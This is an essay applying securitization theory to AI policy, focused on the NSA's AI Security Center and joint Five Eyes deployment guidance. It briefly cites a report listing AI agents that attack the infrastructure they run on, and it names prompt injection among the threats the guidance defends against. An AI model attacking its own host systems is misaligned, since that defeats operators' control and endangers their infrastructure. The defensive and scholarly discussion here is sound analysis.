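# How AI became a security matter through agency routine

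## How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which governments come to treat an issue as a matter of security rather than ordinary politics. Scholars of international relations developed the idea at the end of the Cold War, and others have since applied it to migration, epidemics and climate change. Once an issue is securitized, different officials tend to work on it, and they usually share less of what they learn.

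Artificial intelligence may be a recent example of an issue becoming a security matter. The US National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Whether such events amount to securitization depends on what that process consists of, and scholars disagree about this. The Copenhagen School, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, holds that securitization happens through public claims that an audience accepts. The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, holds that it happens through the routine work of security professionals.

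### The Copenhagen School's account

Wæver argued in his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* that elites make an issue a security problem by calling it one. Security studies had long treated threats as facts that exist before anyone talks about them. Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, a sentence that performs an action rather than describing the world, such as "I do" at a wedding. On this view, a minister who calls an issue a security threat is also claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it.

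Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Each part of the framework matters for the AI cases.

The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares the threat. *Securitization Theory*, a university textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, reproduces the 1998 list of possible actors: political leaders, governments, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. Since the list includes bureaucracies, both schools accept that agencies can securitize an issue, but they disagree about whether an agency has to declare anything to do so.

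The thing to be protected, which the School calls the *referent object*, must have a recognized claim to survival. It is usually the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or the planet's climate.

The *existential threat* is a demanding condition. Wæver had in mind developments that could undercut a state's political order, so that every other question would become irrelevant if the state failed to deal with this one, which is the basis for the claim to priority. But the condition concerns how speakers present a danger and has little to do with how many people it kills. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short explainer, gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism does. Societies accept the accidents as a given, while governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of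 civil rights.

The *audience*, which may be the public or a narrower circle of political or military elites, decides whether the claim succeeds. Until the audience accepts it, the School calls the claim only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Wæver read the events of 1989 in Central and Eastern Europe as a failure of this kind. For decades the communist regimes could label a challenge a security matter and then suppress it. In the final crisis, no one in the elite wanted to issue the call to order, and this method stopped working.

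The speaker gains *extraordinary measures*, which are steps outside the normal rules, such as emergency powers or the use of force. The 1998 framework sorts issues into non-political ones, political ones that governments handle through ordinary debate and procedure, and securitized ones that they remove from that process. Wæver wanted to keep the last category small. His slogan was "less security, more politics", and the School calls the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining *desecuritization*.

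Scholars disagree about how many of these parts are necessary. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), requires a shared understanding that the threat is existential and a call for urgent and exceptional measures. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, rejects the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential. On her looser test, an official who names a threat and then uses it to justify some action may already have done enough to make it a security matter, which would bring in much AI policy that the stricter definition leaves out. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that the framework focuses too much on dominant speakers and the single moment when they intervene. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, similarly find that when applied to American, European and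 Chinese policy texts, the theory is good at explaining why AI reached the security agenda but of limited help in explaining what administrations then do with it.

### The claim that routine is enough

Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the Copenhagen account a "logic of exception" and distinguishes it from a "logic of routine". In the logic of routine, which he associates mainly with Bigo, security need not involve survival or urgency. Bureaucrats and security professionals produce it through everyday decisions about whom to watch, which databases to connect and what equipment to use, and everyone involved gradually learns to treat the issue as a threat. Nobody has to announce the change, so no audience gets the chance to refuse it. Wæver himself described something similar when he remarked that security establishments took up environmental problems after 1989 partly to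 stay relevant and keep their analysts in work.

Suppose researchers discover that a new AI model can plan an attack on the power grid. The interior minister goes before parliament and declares an AI emergency. She argues that the country cannot survive without the grid and that the model endangers it now. She asks for the power to enter data centers and halt the training of models without a court order. This is a securitizing move, because she names a threat to something everybody wants to protect and asks an audience, here parliament, for measures that the law does not normally allow. If parliament votes her down, she has still made the move, but it has failed.

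In the second version, AI becomes a security matter through agency routine rather than a speech. The country's intelligence agency opens an AI desk using its existing budget. The desk hires two engineers from an AI company, tests the model and classifies the findings. A year later, the energy ministry wants to license AI tools for grid operators, and it asks the desk for advice because no one else has seen the results. After another year, officials treat the desk's approval as a condition of every license, although no law requires it. A member of parliament who objects has no earlier vote to challenge and cannot read the findings behind the approvals.

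The second story is also harder to judge. An agency that opens a desk may just be doing its job, and Bourbeau faults the logic of routine for offering little guidance on how to tell security practices from ordinary administration. In the example, the important change comes some time after the hiring, when the energy ministry can no longer decide without the desk. If the desk had published its tests and left the licenses to the ministry, the same staff and budget would be weak evidence of securitization.

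Real cases usually combine the two versions. Bourbeau describes how a freighter, the *East Sea*, ran aground on the French Riviera in February 2001 with 910 Kurdish migrants from Turkey on board. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin did not declare a threat to the nation, but within hours the authorities turned a military base at Fréjus into an improvised detention center and held the passengers there. This looks like the routine version, but ministers had spoken of immigration as a threat through much of the 1990s. In 1993 the interior minister, Charles Pasqua, warned that clandestine immigration could make national cohesion "explode". Officials had also been detaining migrants before a 1992 French law recognized the practice. Bourbeau concludes that researchers should ask how speech and routine reinforce each other, rather than which comes first.

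### AI safety and AI security

The terms *AI safety* and *AI security* recur in every AI case, but institutions use them inconsistently. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, including unintended behavior, bias and loss of human control. AI security covers hostile use of AI, attacks on AI systems and AI's effects on national security.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) makes the clearest attempt to separate safety from security, assigning accidental harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. Its example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Because noise on the line may garble the message, Alice attaches a checksum, a short value computed from the text, which Bob recomputes and compares. The checksum catches accidental changes, but an eavesdropper can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect such tampering, Alice needs a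 code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The message is altered in both cases, but the remedies have little in common. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system may protect its data well but give biased results.

Intent also bears on securitization. Wæver doubted that environmental damage belonged under security, partly because he accepted Buzan's point that such damage is generally unintentional, whereas the security field developed around contests between opposing wills. By that reasoning, an AI system that fails by accident is an awkward subject for a security agency, which is more used to dealing with threats such as a hostile state or a criminal using AI.

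The terms "safety" and "security" overlap in cases of misuse. If a criminal tricks a model into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues count the trick as a security matter, but flaws in the model's own behavior may have made it possible, and those are a safety matter. The terms also overlap in work on biological weapons, where a developer's safety team may train a model to refuse questions about pathogens while intelligence officers look for the people who ask them.

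Governments have classed that risk as either safety or security. In a national security memorandum under President Biden, the White House (2024) included "malicious use" in its definition of AI safety and limited AI security to protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Under those definitions, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital was a safety problem, and the theft of a model was a security problem. Four months later Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, explained the British institute's new name to a parliamentary committee by pointing to its focus on risks "with security implications". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. An official could therefore relabel safety research as security research without changing it, so a new name is poor evidence that the work has changed.

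The terms "AI safety" and "AI security" differ most clearly on bias. Lin and colleagues class it as a safety issue, and the British government said its renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", in a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Loss of control used to fall just as clearly under safety. Lin and colleagues treat a system that pursues the wrong goals as a safety failure because no attacker is involved. More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on, which makes the system itself the attacker and brings part of the control problem into AI security.

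Labor effects do not fit either term well. A program that takes over a clerk's work involves no adversary, and it may behave exactly as its makers intended. Civilian policy does address these effects. When Guo and Zhang mapped which words occur together in official American texts from 2023 to 2025, employment was among the five terms with the strongest links to other well-connected terms. But an agency whose mandate is foreign adversaries has no obvious reason to take up labor effects.

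The field has not agreed on what "safety" and "security" mean. The technology company Cisco, in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), said both terms were inconsistently defined and offered its own definitions, in which safety covers fairness and human values. Gekker and colleagues, who drew on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, still list agreement on terminology as work to be done. Some members of the group disclose that they work for or own companies that sell AI security testing or tools for monitoring agents, and that their recommendations could enlarge those markets. The problem is different in Chinese, where a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang found it to be the most connected term in the Chinese policy texts.

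### The agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, mostly in public and mostly for voluntary use. It also houses CAISI, the federal center for testing AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, much of which private companies own. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office works to bring data and AI tools into military use.

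Britain's nearest equivalent to the NSA is GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, which also combines interception with defense. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies and citizens and responds to serious cyber incidents. The NSA and GCHQ cooperate closely within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

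NIST ordinarily publishes its findings. The NSA and GCHQ also publish security advice, but much of their work starts out secret, so whether outsiders ever see a test result can depend on which agency handles it.

### What classification means

To classify information is to restrict it by law or official rule because its release could harm national security. The United States uses three levels, based on how much harm officials expect from a leak. They expect "damage" from a leak of Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers most ordinary government business.

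A *clearance* is the government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also have a *need to know*, meaning that their duties require it. An NSA analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies foreign malware has no automatic right to read a colleague's tests of an American AI model. A university researcher who invented the test but has no clearance may never learn how the model scored, even if the method remains in print.

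## The Paris School account and the tests it must pass

Bigo and the scholars around him study security through the people who do it for a living: police officers, soldiers, customs inspectors, intelligence analysts and the companies that work for them. In *Security Practices*, a survey essay Bigo co-wrote, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) decline to define security because they think the word covers many activities with no common core. In their view, researchers can instead study the process by which a group decides whom to protect and whom to treat as a danger. They call this process "(in)securitization" because they hold that pursuing maximum security always produces insecurity as well.

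### What Bourdieu and Foucault contribute

The School takes the idea of a *field* from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is a social space in which people compete for the same prizes with unequal resources, such as money, rank and expertise. Balzacq and colleagues liken it to a magnetic field, because the prizes draw people in, and to a battlefield, because agencies try to take over one another's work. Members must meet certain requirements to enter, which helps explain why they can be both allies and rivals. Counter-terrorism agencies, for example, quarreled over means and ends during the "war on terror", but they shared a picture of the enemy as a clandestine group hiding among the population.

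Bourdieu also supplies the concept of *habitus*, the lasting dispositions that people acquire in the fields where they work. A detective and an infantry officer will react differently to the same stranger at a checkpoint, without having to think about it. The Paris School's account therefore doesn't depend on a plot. Officials may turn an issue into a security matter unintentionally, by doing what their profession has taught them to do.

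Bourdieu's concepts work best for studying people who share a trade. To connect different trades, the School uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, a varied set of things (laws, buildings, regulations, scientific claims, moral beliefs) and the relations among them. It includes both what people say and what they leave unsaid. Balzacq and colleagues stress that no powerful group designs the whole, and that resistance is part of it.

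Their example is the French waiting zone, where the authorities hold newly arrived refugees and unwanted migrants. French law separates the country's legal border from its territorial one, so a person can stand in a Paris airport without having legally entered France. Detainees there have less access to a judge and weaker rights of appeal, and the police can hold them for longer than ordinary criminal procedure allows. The law later extended the zone to wherever a detainee has to go for administrative or medical reasons, so a migrant taken from the airport to a hospital is still legally outside the country. France could do this without suspending the constitution because legislatures routinely draw legal boundaries.

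### How unease becomes routine

Bigo describes the work of security professionals as the management of unease. It starts with a vague worry, such as one about crime or migration, which agencies take up, or encourage if it does not yet exist. In a 2002 passage that Bourbeau quotes, Bigo says they do this "to affirm their role as providers of protection and security". They then turn the worry into expertise by collecting data, choosing the categories and deciding which groups to watch. The standing they have earned from work against terrorists and spies carries over to new targets, such as people crossing borders. Eventually other officials take the arrangement for granted. In a later article in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo adds that this kind of fear produces lists of "persons of interest" rather than indicators of dangerous changes in society.

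In *What's in an act?* (2011), Jef Huysmans argued that banal practices and devices, which he called "little security nothings", had largely displaced the public declaration of a threat. For example, a parliament would not debate a programmer's decision to add a nationality field to a database, but the field may later determine whom the police stop. Huysmans saw this as a problem for the theory, because a speech act is something that a person does and that others can answer. If security is produced through little security nothings instead, it is no longer clear what a political act would be.

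Balzacq (2008), in *The Policy Tools of Securitization*, argued that securitization happens through policy instruments and that an issue can become a security matter without the assent of any identifiable audience. His case was the exchange of information in the European Union's fight against terrorism. He defined an instrument of securitization as embodying "a specific threat image". Whoever designs the instrument must decide what the danger looks like and what officials should do about it, and everyone who uses it afterward works from those decisions.

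The EU's justice and home affairs databases show what he means. They differ in what they collect, how long they keep it and who may retrieve it. But they all sort the people who enter and move around the EU into categories, and they commit the police to tracing and locating people through stored data. An officer with no opinion about migrants will still run a search that treats them as possible suspects.

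Balzacq and colleagues distinguish regulatory instruments, which permit or forbid conduct, from capacity instruments, such as information, training and force. In AI policy, a rule that developers must submit their models for testing would be a regulatory instrument, and the test would be a capacity instrument.

### Three worlds at Europe's borders

Bigo applied the approach to EU border control in *The (in)securitization practices of the three universes of EU border control* (2014), an empirical study that distinguished three professional worlds. The navy and other military services think in terms of deterrence and force. Border guards and police interrogate and detain people. Database analysts track populations on the move and profile travelers as trusted or untrusted. Each group has its own practical sense of what controlling a border means, which it adjusts to local conditions. This sense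 affects whether the group makes full use of satellites, biometric identifiers, body scanners and shared data. Bigo concluded that work routines and professional dispositions matter more than how the actors justify what they do.

Three kinds of official might deal with a woman who wants to travel from Tunis to Marseille. If she boards a crowded boat, a naval officer sees a vessel to intercept. When she reaches the quay, a border guard checks who she is and decides whether to hold her. If she applies for a visa, an analyst may compare her record with others and flag it before she leaves home. All three could cite the same minister's speech about protecting Europe, but we couldn't tell from the speech which of these things would happen to her.

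The analysts have since gained influence. Bigo's chapter in *European Security, Borders, Crime and EU Law* (Gaudêncio, Bigo and colleagues, 2025) concerns eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. He describes how data managers, systems engineers and cybersecurity specialists, whom he calls a guild, moved from the margins of European internal security to a position where they could compete to define it. Many had worked in both government and business. They claimed to be more scientific and less coercive than the police, promised prevention, and found allies among criminal investigators and border guards. The police and other established services failed to see how important the newcomers had become.

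Other groups had stayed out of the field because they objected to a police view of security or did not think it concerned them. By the time they wanted a say, interior ministries had a near monopoly on the subject. The guild had come to describe legal protections such as privacy rules as "silos" and "slowness".

This history matters for AI because engineers hold most of the relevant knowledge there too, and many work for companies. If Bigo is right, their arrival in a security agency could change the agency as much as it changes them. His evidence needs some care because he writes as a critic who thinks security should serve freedom and who rejects the usual talk of balancing the two. Readers can accept his description of the three worlds without sharing that view, but testing his claim that routines matter more than words requires cases in which the words changed and the routines did not.

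### Objections to the account

Critics most often complain that the concept excludes nothing. If database fields and passport scans can securitize an issue, then perhaps payroll and office cleaning can too. Bourbeau argues that scholars of routine must either limit which practices they count or explain how they choose them. Balzacq's definition offers a partial answer, because it admits only instruments that have an idea of a threat built into them. It would include a test of whether a chatbot can help a hostile state break into a power company, but not a test of whether the chatbot answers as accurately in Welsh as in English. Analysts may still disagree about harder cases, such as a test for false medical advice, which could serve a hospital regulator or an agency worried about foreign disinformation.

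Another worry is that the public cannot refuse a change that nobody announces, which is a problem for democracy. Huysmans raises this himself, and he treats it as a question for research rather than a reason to go back to studying speeches. The French waiting zones suggest that the problem is real but not total. Parliament voted on the law, and in the 1990s the Red Cross, the UN refugee agency and other organizations gained partial access to the detention centers. Outsiders could therefore intervene at times, but only over details of an existing system, not over whether migration should be a security matter at all.

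Another fair objection is that routine often follows an exceptional event. Many of the joint counter-terrorism centers that interest the Paris School date from after the attacks of September 2001, and it would be odd to explain them by office habits alone. Balzacq and colleagues reply that the exception outlasts the crisis. Once a government uses soldiers against terrorism at home, it reorganizes the professions involved and blurs the line between a criminal and an enemy, so it cannot return to the earlier state of affairs. This reply defends the importance of routine but concedes that a shock may come first.

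Bourbeau adds two criticisms of his own. The first is that Bigo, by concentrating on security professionals, confuses being authorized to speak with being able to speak with authority. In the 1990s, for example, editorial writers at *Le Figaro*, who held no office, told the French government to treat the fight against immigration as a "new form of war". The second is that a focus on routine makes the world look more stable than it is. Bigo's account of the database guild partly answers both criticisms, since it shows outsiders entering the field and changing it. It does less to explain sudden changes, when officials depart from their habits within weeks.

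### Bourbeau's case for combining exception and routine

Because of these faults, Bourbeau proposes using the logic of exception and the logic of routine together. He thinks they have more in common than their advocates admit. Both treat security as something people do, whether by speaking or by working, and in both, earlier choices restrict later ones, which political scientists call *path dependence*. A speech or a crisis can open a new path at what he calls a critical juncture, and routine then explains how the new arrangement becomes "locked in".

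His example is French migration policy. Asylum applications in France fell from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992, even as the number of refugees worldwide rose. Ministers still spoke of a growing danger. In November 1991 the interior minister, Philippe Marchand, called uncontrolled migration a threat to the country's fundamental national interest. The 1992 law on the existing practice of detention followed eight months later.

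Events after the 1997 election are better evidence for the Paris School. Lionel Jospin's Socialist government spoke of migration in fairly positive terms, but the detention system stayed in place. The number of detainees rose from about 3,900 in 1992 to about 5,000 in 1996 and more than 7,000 in 1998. In 2003 a new law raised the maximum period of detention from 20 to 32 days. Later events again favor exception. In July 2010, after riots in Grenoble, President Nicolas Sarkozy blamed poorly regulated immigration and announced that he wanted to strip some immigrants of their citizenship. Bourbeau regards that speech as a break that made policy harsher.

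The case cannot show how much speeches and routines each contributed, and Bourbeau does not claim to have a full theory. An account that combines the two also risks fitting any outcome. It becomes testable only if researchers say in advance what they would expect to see when routine contributes more than speeches. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, finds the debate still split between "philosophical" and "sociological" readings of the theory after 35 years.

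### A study of AI policy texts

Guo and Zhang applied Foucault's dispositif to AI policy in January 2026. They gathered official texts issued between 2023 and 2025 in the European Union, the United States and China, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They asked whether governments that all talk about "safety" mean the same thing by it.

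They used *semantic network analysis*, which maps how words occur together. A program joins fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then moves a window 15 terms wide through each text and records which terms fall inside it together. Common words share windows by chance, so the authors score each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

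Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart. The paper draws the pairs as a network, leaving out weakly linked ones except for frequent links to a few essential terms such as "AI" and "safety". It counts each term's links and also computes a second score that gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. The paper treats terms that rank high on this second score as a sign of how a government puts its policy into effect.

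"Safety" was associated with different words in each set of texts. In the EU texts it was closest to "health" (0.52), and the top terms on the second score concerned certification, led by "conformity assessment". In the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), while "security" scored only 0.15. In the Chinese texts the combined word for safety and security was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize and China as infrastructure to keep in line with political order. If so, an agreement on "AI safety" among the three could hide that they are governing different things.

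The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property rests on very little text, perhaps only one or two sentences. The published scores and counts imply about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. If the window moves one term at a time, a single mention of a word falls inside 15 windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15. Each word therefore probably occurs only once in the American material, close to the word "safety".

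A study of texts can show which words officials use together in public and which procedures they write into law. With texts from several periods it could also show changes in vocabulary, although this study pools three years of texts. Even with a larger corpus, it could not show who runs a test, who reads the results or whether anyone enforces the rule. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts state an ideal that administrators may not follow, and they suggest fieldwork to address this. The gap between text and practice is a larger problem for the Paris School, because a dispositif includes what nobody says and a classified evaluation leaves few words to count.

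### Five signs and four rival explanations

If AI has become a security matter through routine, the Paris School's account leads one to expect five things in the record.

1. Security staff take over the work. People from intelligence, defense or policing come to decide what to test and what the results mean. A civilian team that hires one former intelligence officer is weak evidence of this.
2. Secrecy rules govern it. Officials classify methods or results that a civilian body would normally have published.
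3. The risks measured narrow to security risks. Tests that assume an adversary, such as those for cyberattacks and biological weapons, continue or grow, while work on bias, accidents or jobs shrinks.
4. Money and contracts follow. Agencies and companies then have budgets and sales that depend on the issue remaining a security matter.
5. The change holds without a declared emergency. It lasts after the official who began it has left or the event that prompted it has passed.

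Staffing, secrecy, narrower tests and money could also follow a minister's speech. Only the absence of a declared emergency distinguishes the Paris account from the Copenhagen one, so that sign is especially important. The signs may also have causes that neither account includes.

The simplest explanation is that AI models have become more capable and so more dangerous. If that is true, governments would be negligent not to involve their security agencies. Official attention should then grow when tests reveal new abilities, and governments would have no need to drop work on other risks. French asylum policy shows that the official response can diverge from the measured problem, but not that it has done so for AI. A danger can also be both real and securitized. Greater capability may explain why a government acts, but it does not by itself explain why the government gives the job to a secret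 agency instead of a public one.

Party politics should produce changes that begin soon after an election and can be reversed at the next one. A new government may, for example, rename an institute or cancel its predecessor's program to please supporters. If staff, secrecy rules and contracts instead survive a change of party, as detention did in France under Jospin, party politics is a poor explanation for them.

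The turf explanation is harder to separate from the Paris School's account, because Bigo also says that security professionals fight over funding and missions. But an agency that only wants to grow should be willing to take on any AI work that brings in money, including work on bias or employment, and should play down threats that would strengthen its rivals. The Paris School expects competing agencies to share a view of the threat even as they fight over who will handle it. Evidence that agencies agree on the danger and turn down work unrelated to it would favor the Paris account.

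The remaining possibility is industrial policy, in which a government uses the language of security to support its own AI companies through purchases, subsidies or barriers to foreign competitors. This would also bring money and contracts, but officials would have little reason to classify test results that make domestic products look good. They would also be reluctant to let a security agency delay a profitable release, so a government that accepts such delays is probably doing more than promoting an industry.

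## The NSA's AI Security Center and the Five Eyes guidance

General Paul Nakasone, then the director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023. The center was to combine the agency's existing AI security activities, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), a report from the Defense Department's news service. Matishak noted in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that the general did not say who would lead the center or how large it might grow. Tahira Mammen was its chief a year later, when she appeared in the NSA podcast episode *AI and the Future of National Security* (2024).

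### Origins and mandate

The center grew out of a study of AI that Congress directed the NSA to carry out. DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* reports that one of the study's key findings was a need for AI security, which Nakasone regarded as part of the agency's existing duties. Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* quotes a more specific news story, which reported that the study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The center's origin resembles that of the intelligence agency's AI desk in the earlier example, except that elected legislators had asked for the study. The NSA's finding may well have been correct, but a labor ministry asked to study AI would probably have found a different problem.

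Nakasone gave the center the job of developing good practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It was mainly meant to help military suppliers and the operators of national security systems (government networks that handle military, intelligence and classified work) adopt AI securely. In a press release the following spring, the NSA (2024) added that the center would detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems and keep the agency ahead of its adversaries' techniques.

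The NSA put the AI Security Center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates, which makes it easier to work with engineers who have no clearance. The parent center gives free cybersecurity services to any company that has a Pentagon contract or access to the department's non-public information, as the NSA explains on its website. Suppose the agency learns from intercepted messages that foreign hackers want to copy a model from a contractor's servers. It can warn the contractor and publish general advice for everyone else without revealing how it knows. Outsiders can judge whether the advice is sound engineering, but they cannot check the intelligence about the threat.

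At the launch, Nakasone said that AI security meant protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". That phrase alone could cover a model that learns prejudice from its training data. His next sentence narrowed it to protection from digital attacks, theft and damage, and the White House memorandum of 2024 defined AI security in nearly the same words a year later. He also warned that adversaries would try to steal American advances in AI, but he did not ask for exceptional powers or claim that the country's survival was at stake. The speech therefore does not meet Buzan and Wæver's definition of securitization. It might meet Floyd's looser test, since he named a threat and used it to justify a new office.

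The center's place in the agency may soon change. General Joshua Rudd, who became director in March 2026, wants five new organizations, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, at full capacity by mid-January 2027, according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), an article on a partisan site that relays another outlet's reporting. Nakasone had put AI security under cybersecurity because he saw it as a cybersecurity task, but Rudd's plan would make AI a mission of equal rank. *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital*, a Romanian column by Grumaz (2026), cautions that it is unclear whether the new organizations will replace the existing directorates or sit on top of them.

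A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. For now the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Anyone searching for the center's later work will need to use both terms.

### The guidance from 2023 to 2026

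The center's most visible work is a set of manuals that the NSA publishes with other agencies, mostly from the Five Eyes. The NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and other partners released the first, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, on November 27, 2023, two months after Nakasone's speech. The center did not lead that manual, which is for people who build AI systems as well as those who run them. The Australian Signals Directorate followed in January 2024 with *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*.

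The center led work on its first document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which came out on April 15, 2024. At the time it planned a series on subjects such as data security, the authenticity of content, model testing and incident response. *AI Data Security*, published on May 22, 2025, covers protecting the data that organizations use to train and operate AI systems. The press releases that the NSA has tagged with the center's name include only these two manuals. The center's public output has been small, though the tag may be incomplete and the center may do much of its work privately with companies.

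Later guidance came from the wider group of agencies. On December 3, 2025, the NSA joined CISA, the Australians and others in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* followed, covering AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The NSA announced it on April 30, 2026, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), and CISA announced it the next day (CISA, 2026).

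### What the April 2024 document asks for

Seven agencies wrote the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The American ones are CISA, the FBI and the NSA, which took part through its AI Security Center. The other four are the national cyber centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, each part of its country's signals intelligence agency. NIST is not an author, but the document aligns its advice with cybersecurity goals that NIST and CISA developed.

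The guidance addresses organizations that run an AI system somebody else built, either on their own premises or in a private cloud, and especially those that expect serious attackers. It does not cover companies whose staff only use a chatbot on the developer's servers. The NSA intended the guidance for national security systems and defense contractors but said others could use it.

Much of the advice is ordinary computer security. Operators should encrypt stored data, require strong authentication, install updates promptly and hire outside experts to attempt a break-in. They should also ask the developer for a *threat model*, a written account of who might attack the system and how. Some of the measures are more specific to AI:

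- **Protect the model's weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has in effect copied the model. The document recommends keeping them in an isolated store and limiting access to a few people, with two needed to act together.
- **Check the model before and during use.** The operator should verify digital signatures to confirm where the model came from and that nobody has altered it, and should inspect it in a separate zone before connecting it to the organization's network.
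- **Validate inputs.** Software should screen what users send to the model, because an attacker can hide instructions in ordinary-looking text, a trick known as *prompt injection*.
- **Log and monitor.** The operator should record inputs, outputs and errors, and set alarms for signs of an attack, such as the same query arriving many times.

The guidance has three goals, which it shares with the center. The first is to improve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, a standard formula in computer security. It means that only authorized people can read the data, nobody has tampered with it, and the system works when needed. The other two are to fix known weaknesses and to detect and respond to malicious activity.

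Suppose a hospital buys a model to rank emergency patients by urgency and follows every recommendation in the guidance, including securing the weights, checking signatures and logging each query. The model was trained on records in which doctors had often missed heart attacks in women, so it ranks women with chest pain too low. No one has stolen or altered anything, and the system is always available, so it meets the standard of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The guidance does tell operators to test accuracy when they modify or replace a model, but this could expose the fault only if the hospital compared results for women and men, which the guidance does not suggest.

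The document never mentions bias, discrimination, job losses or the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals its operators did not intend.

### Adversaries and attack surfaces

An *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker could try to get into a system. The NSA describes AI on the center's web page as opening "a large and volatile attack surface". The phrase is accurate for a security engineer, but it implies that the main thing to know about AI is where an enemy might enter.

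The checklist's treatment of *data drift* is an example. Drift occurs when the data reaching a model gradually diverge from the data it learned from. A model that forecasts electricity demand may get worse, for example, as more households buy electric cars. This is usually a maintenance problem with no attacker. The April 2024 document tells operators to watch for drift because, like repetitive queries, it could be a sign that someone has compromised the model. An engineer who follows this advice will look for the right symptom but may report it to the security team first.

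The document also affects who handles AI inside an organization. It recommends that whoever is accountable for the organization's cybersecurity also be accountable for the AI system's. It specifically encourages data science, infrastructure and cybersecurity staff to raise concerns. The hospital's doctors could still speak up, but the named staff are the most likely to think of a risk as an intrusion or a technical failure.

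The document fits Balzacq's definition of a security instrument well, since that definition requires a built-in image of a threat. According to its introduction, malicious actors, who have long stolen data and intellectual property, "may seek to co-opt deployed AI systems". Seven months earlier, Nakasone had said that adversaries with the same history "will seek to co-opt our advances in AI". The wording is too similar to be a coincidence. Perhaps the drafters borrowed from the speech, or both texts drew on the same internal briefing. Either way, a general's warning about America's rivals reappeared as background in a technical manual for readers in five countries, a small example of the mixture of speech and routine that Bourbeau recommends studying.

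Joint authorship gives several governments the same picture of the threat at once. Each agency can issue the text under its own name, so an official in Wellington receives it as New Zealand's advice and one in Ottawa as Canada's. Unlike a law, the guidance doesn't need a legislature's approval. But the Five Eyes agencies have cooperated for decades and probably agreed about most of this beforehand. Joint publication is good evidence that they share a definition of the problem. To show that the guidance changed an agency's view, researchers would need to find one that had defined AI risk differently before it signed.

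### The case for reading the guidance as a manual

The significance of this guidance can be overstated. The agencies describe the April 2024 document as part of their cybersecurity missions, and nobody expects security guidance to discuss whether the systems it protects are good for people. Its advice is reasonable, because a stolen model can be very costly to its owner. The agencies published the document with no restriction on sharing, so it lacks the secrecy that can be a sign of securitization. They also state that the practices may not suit every organization, and they claim no authority over other risks of AI.

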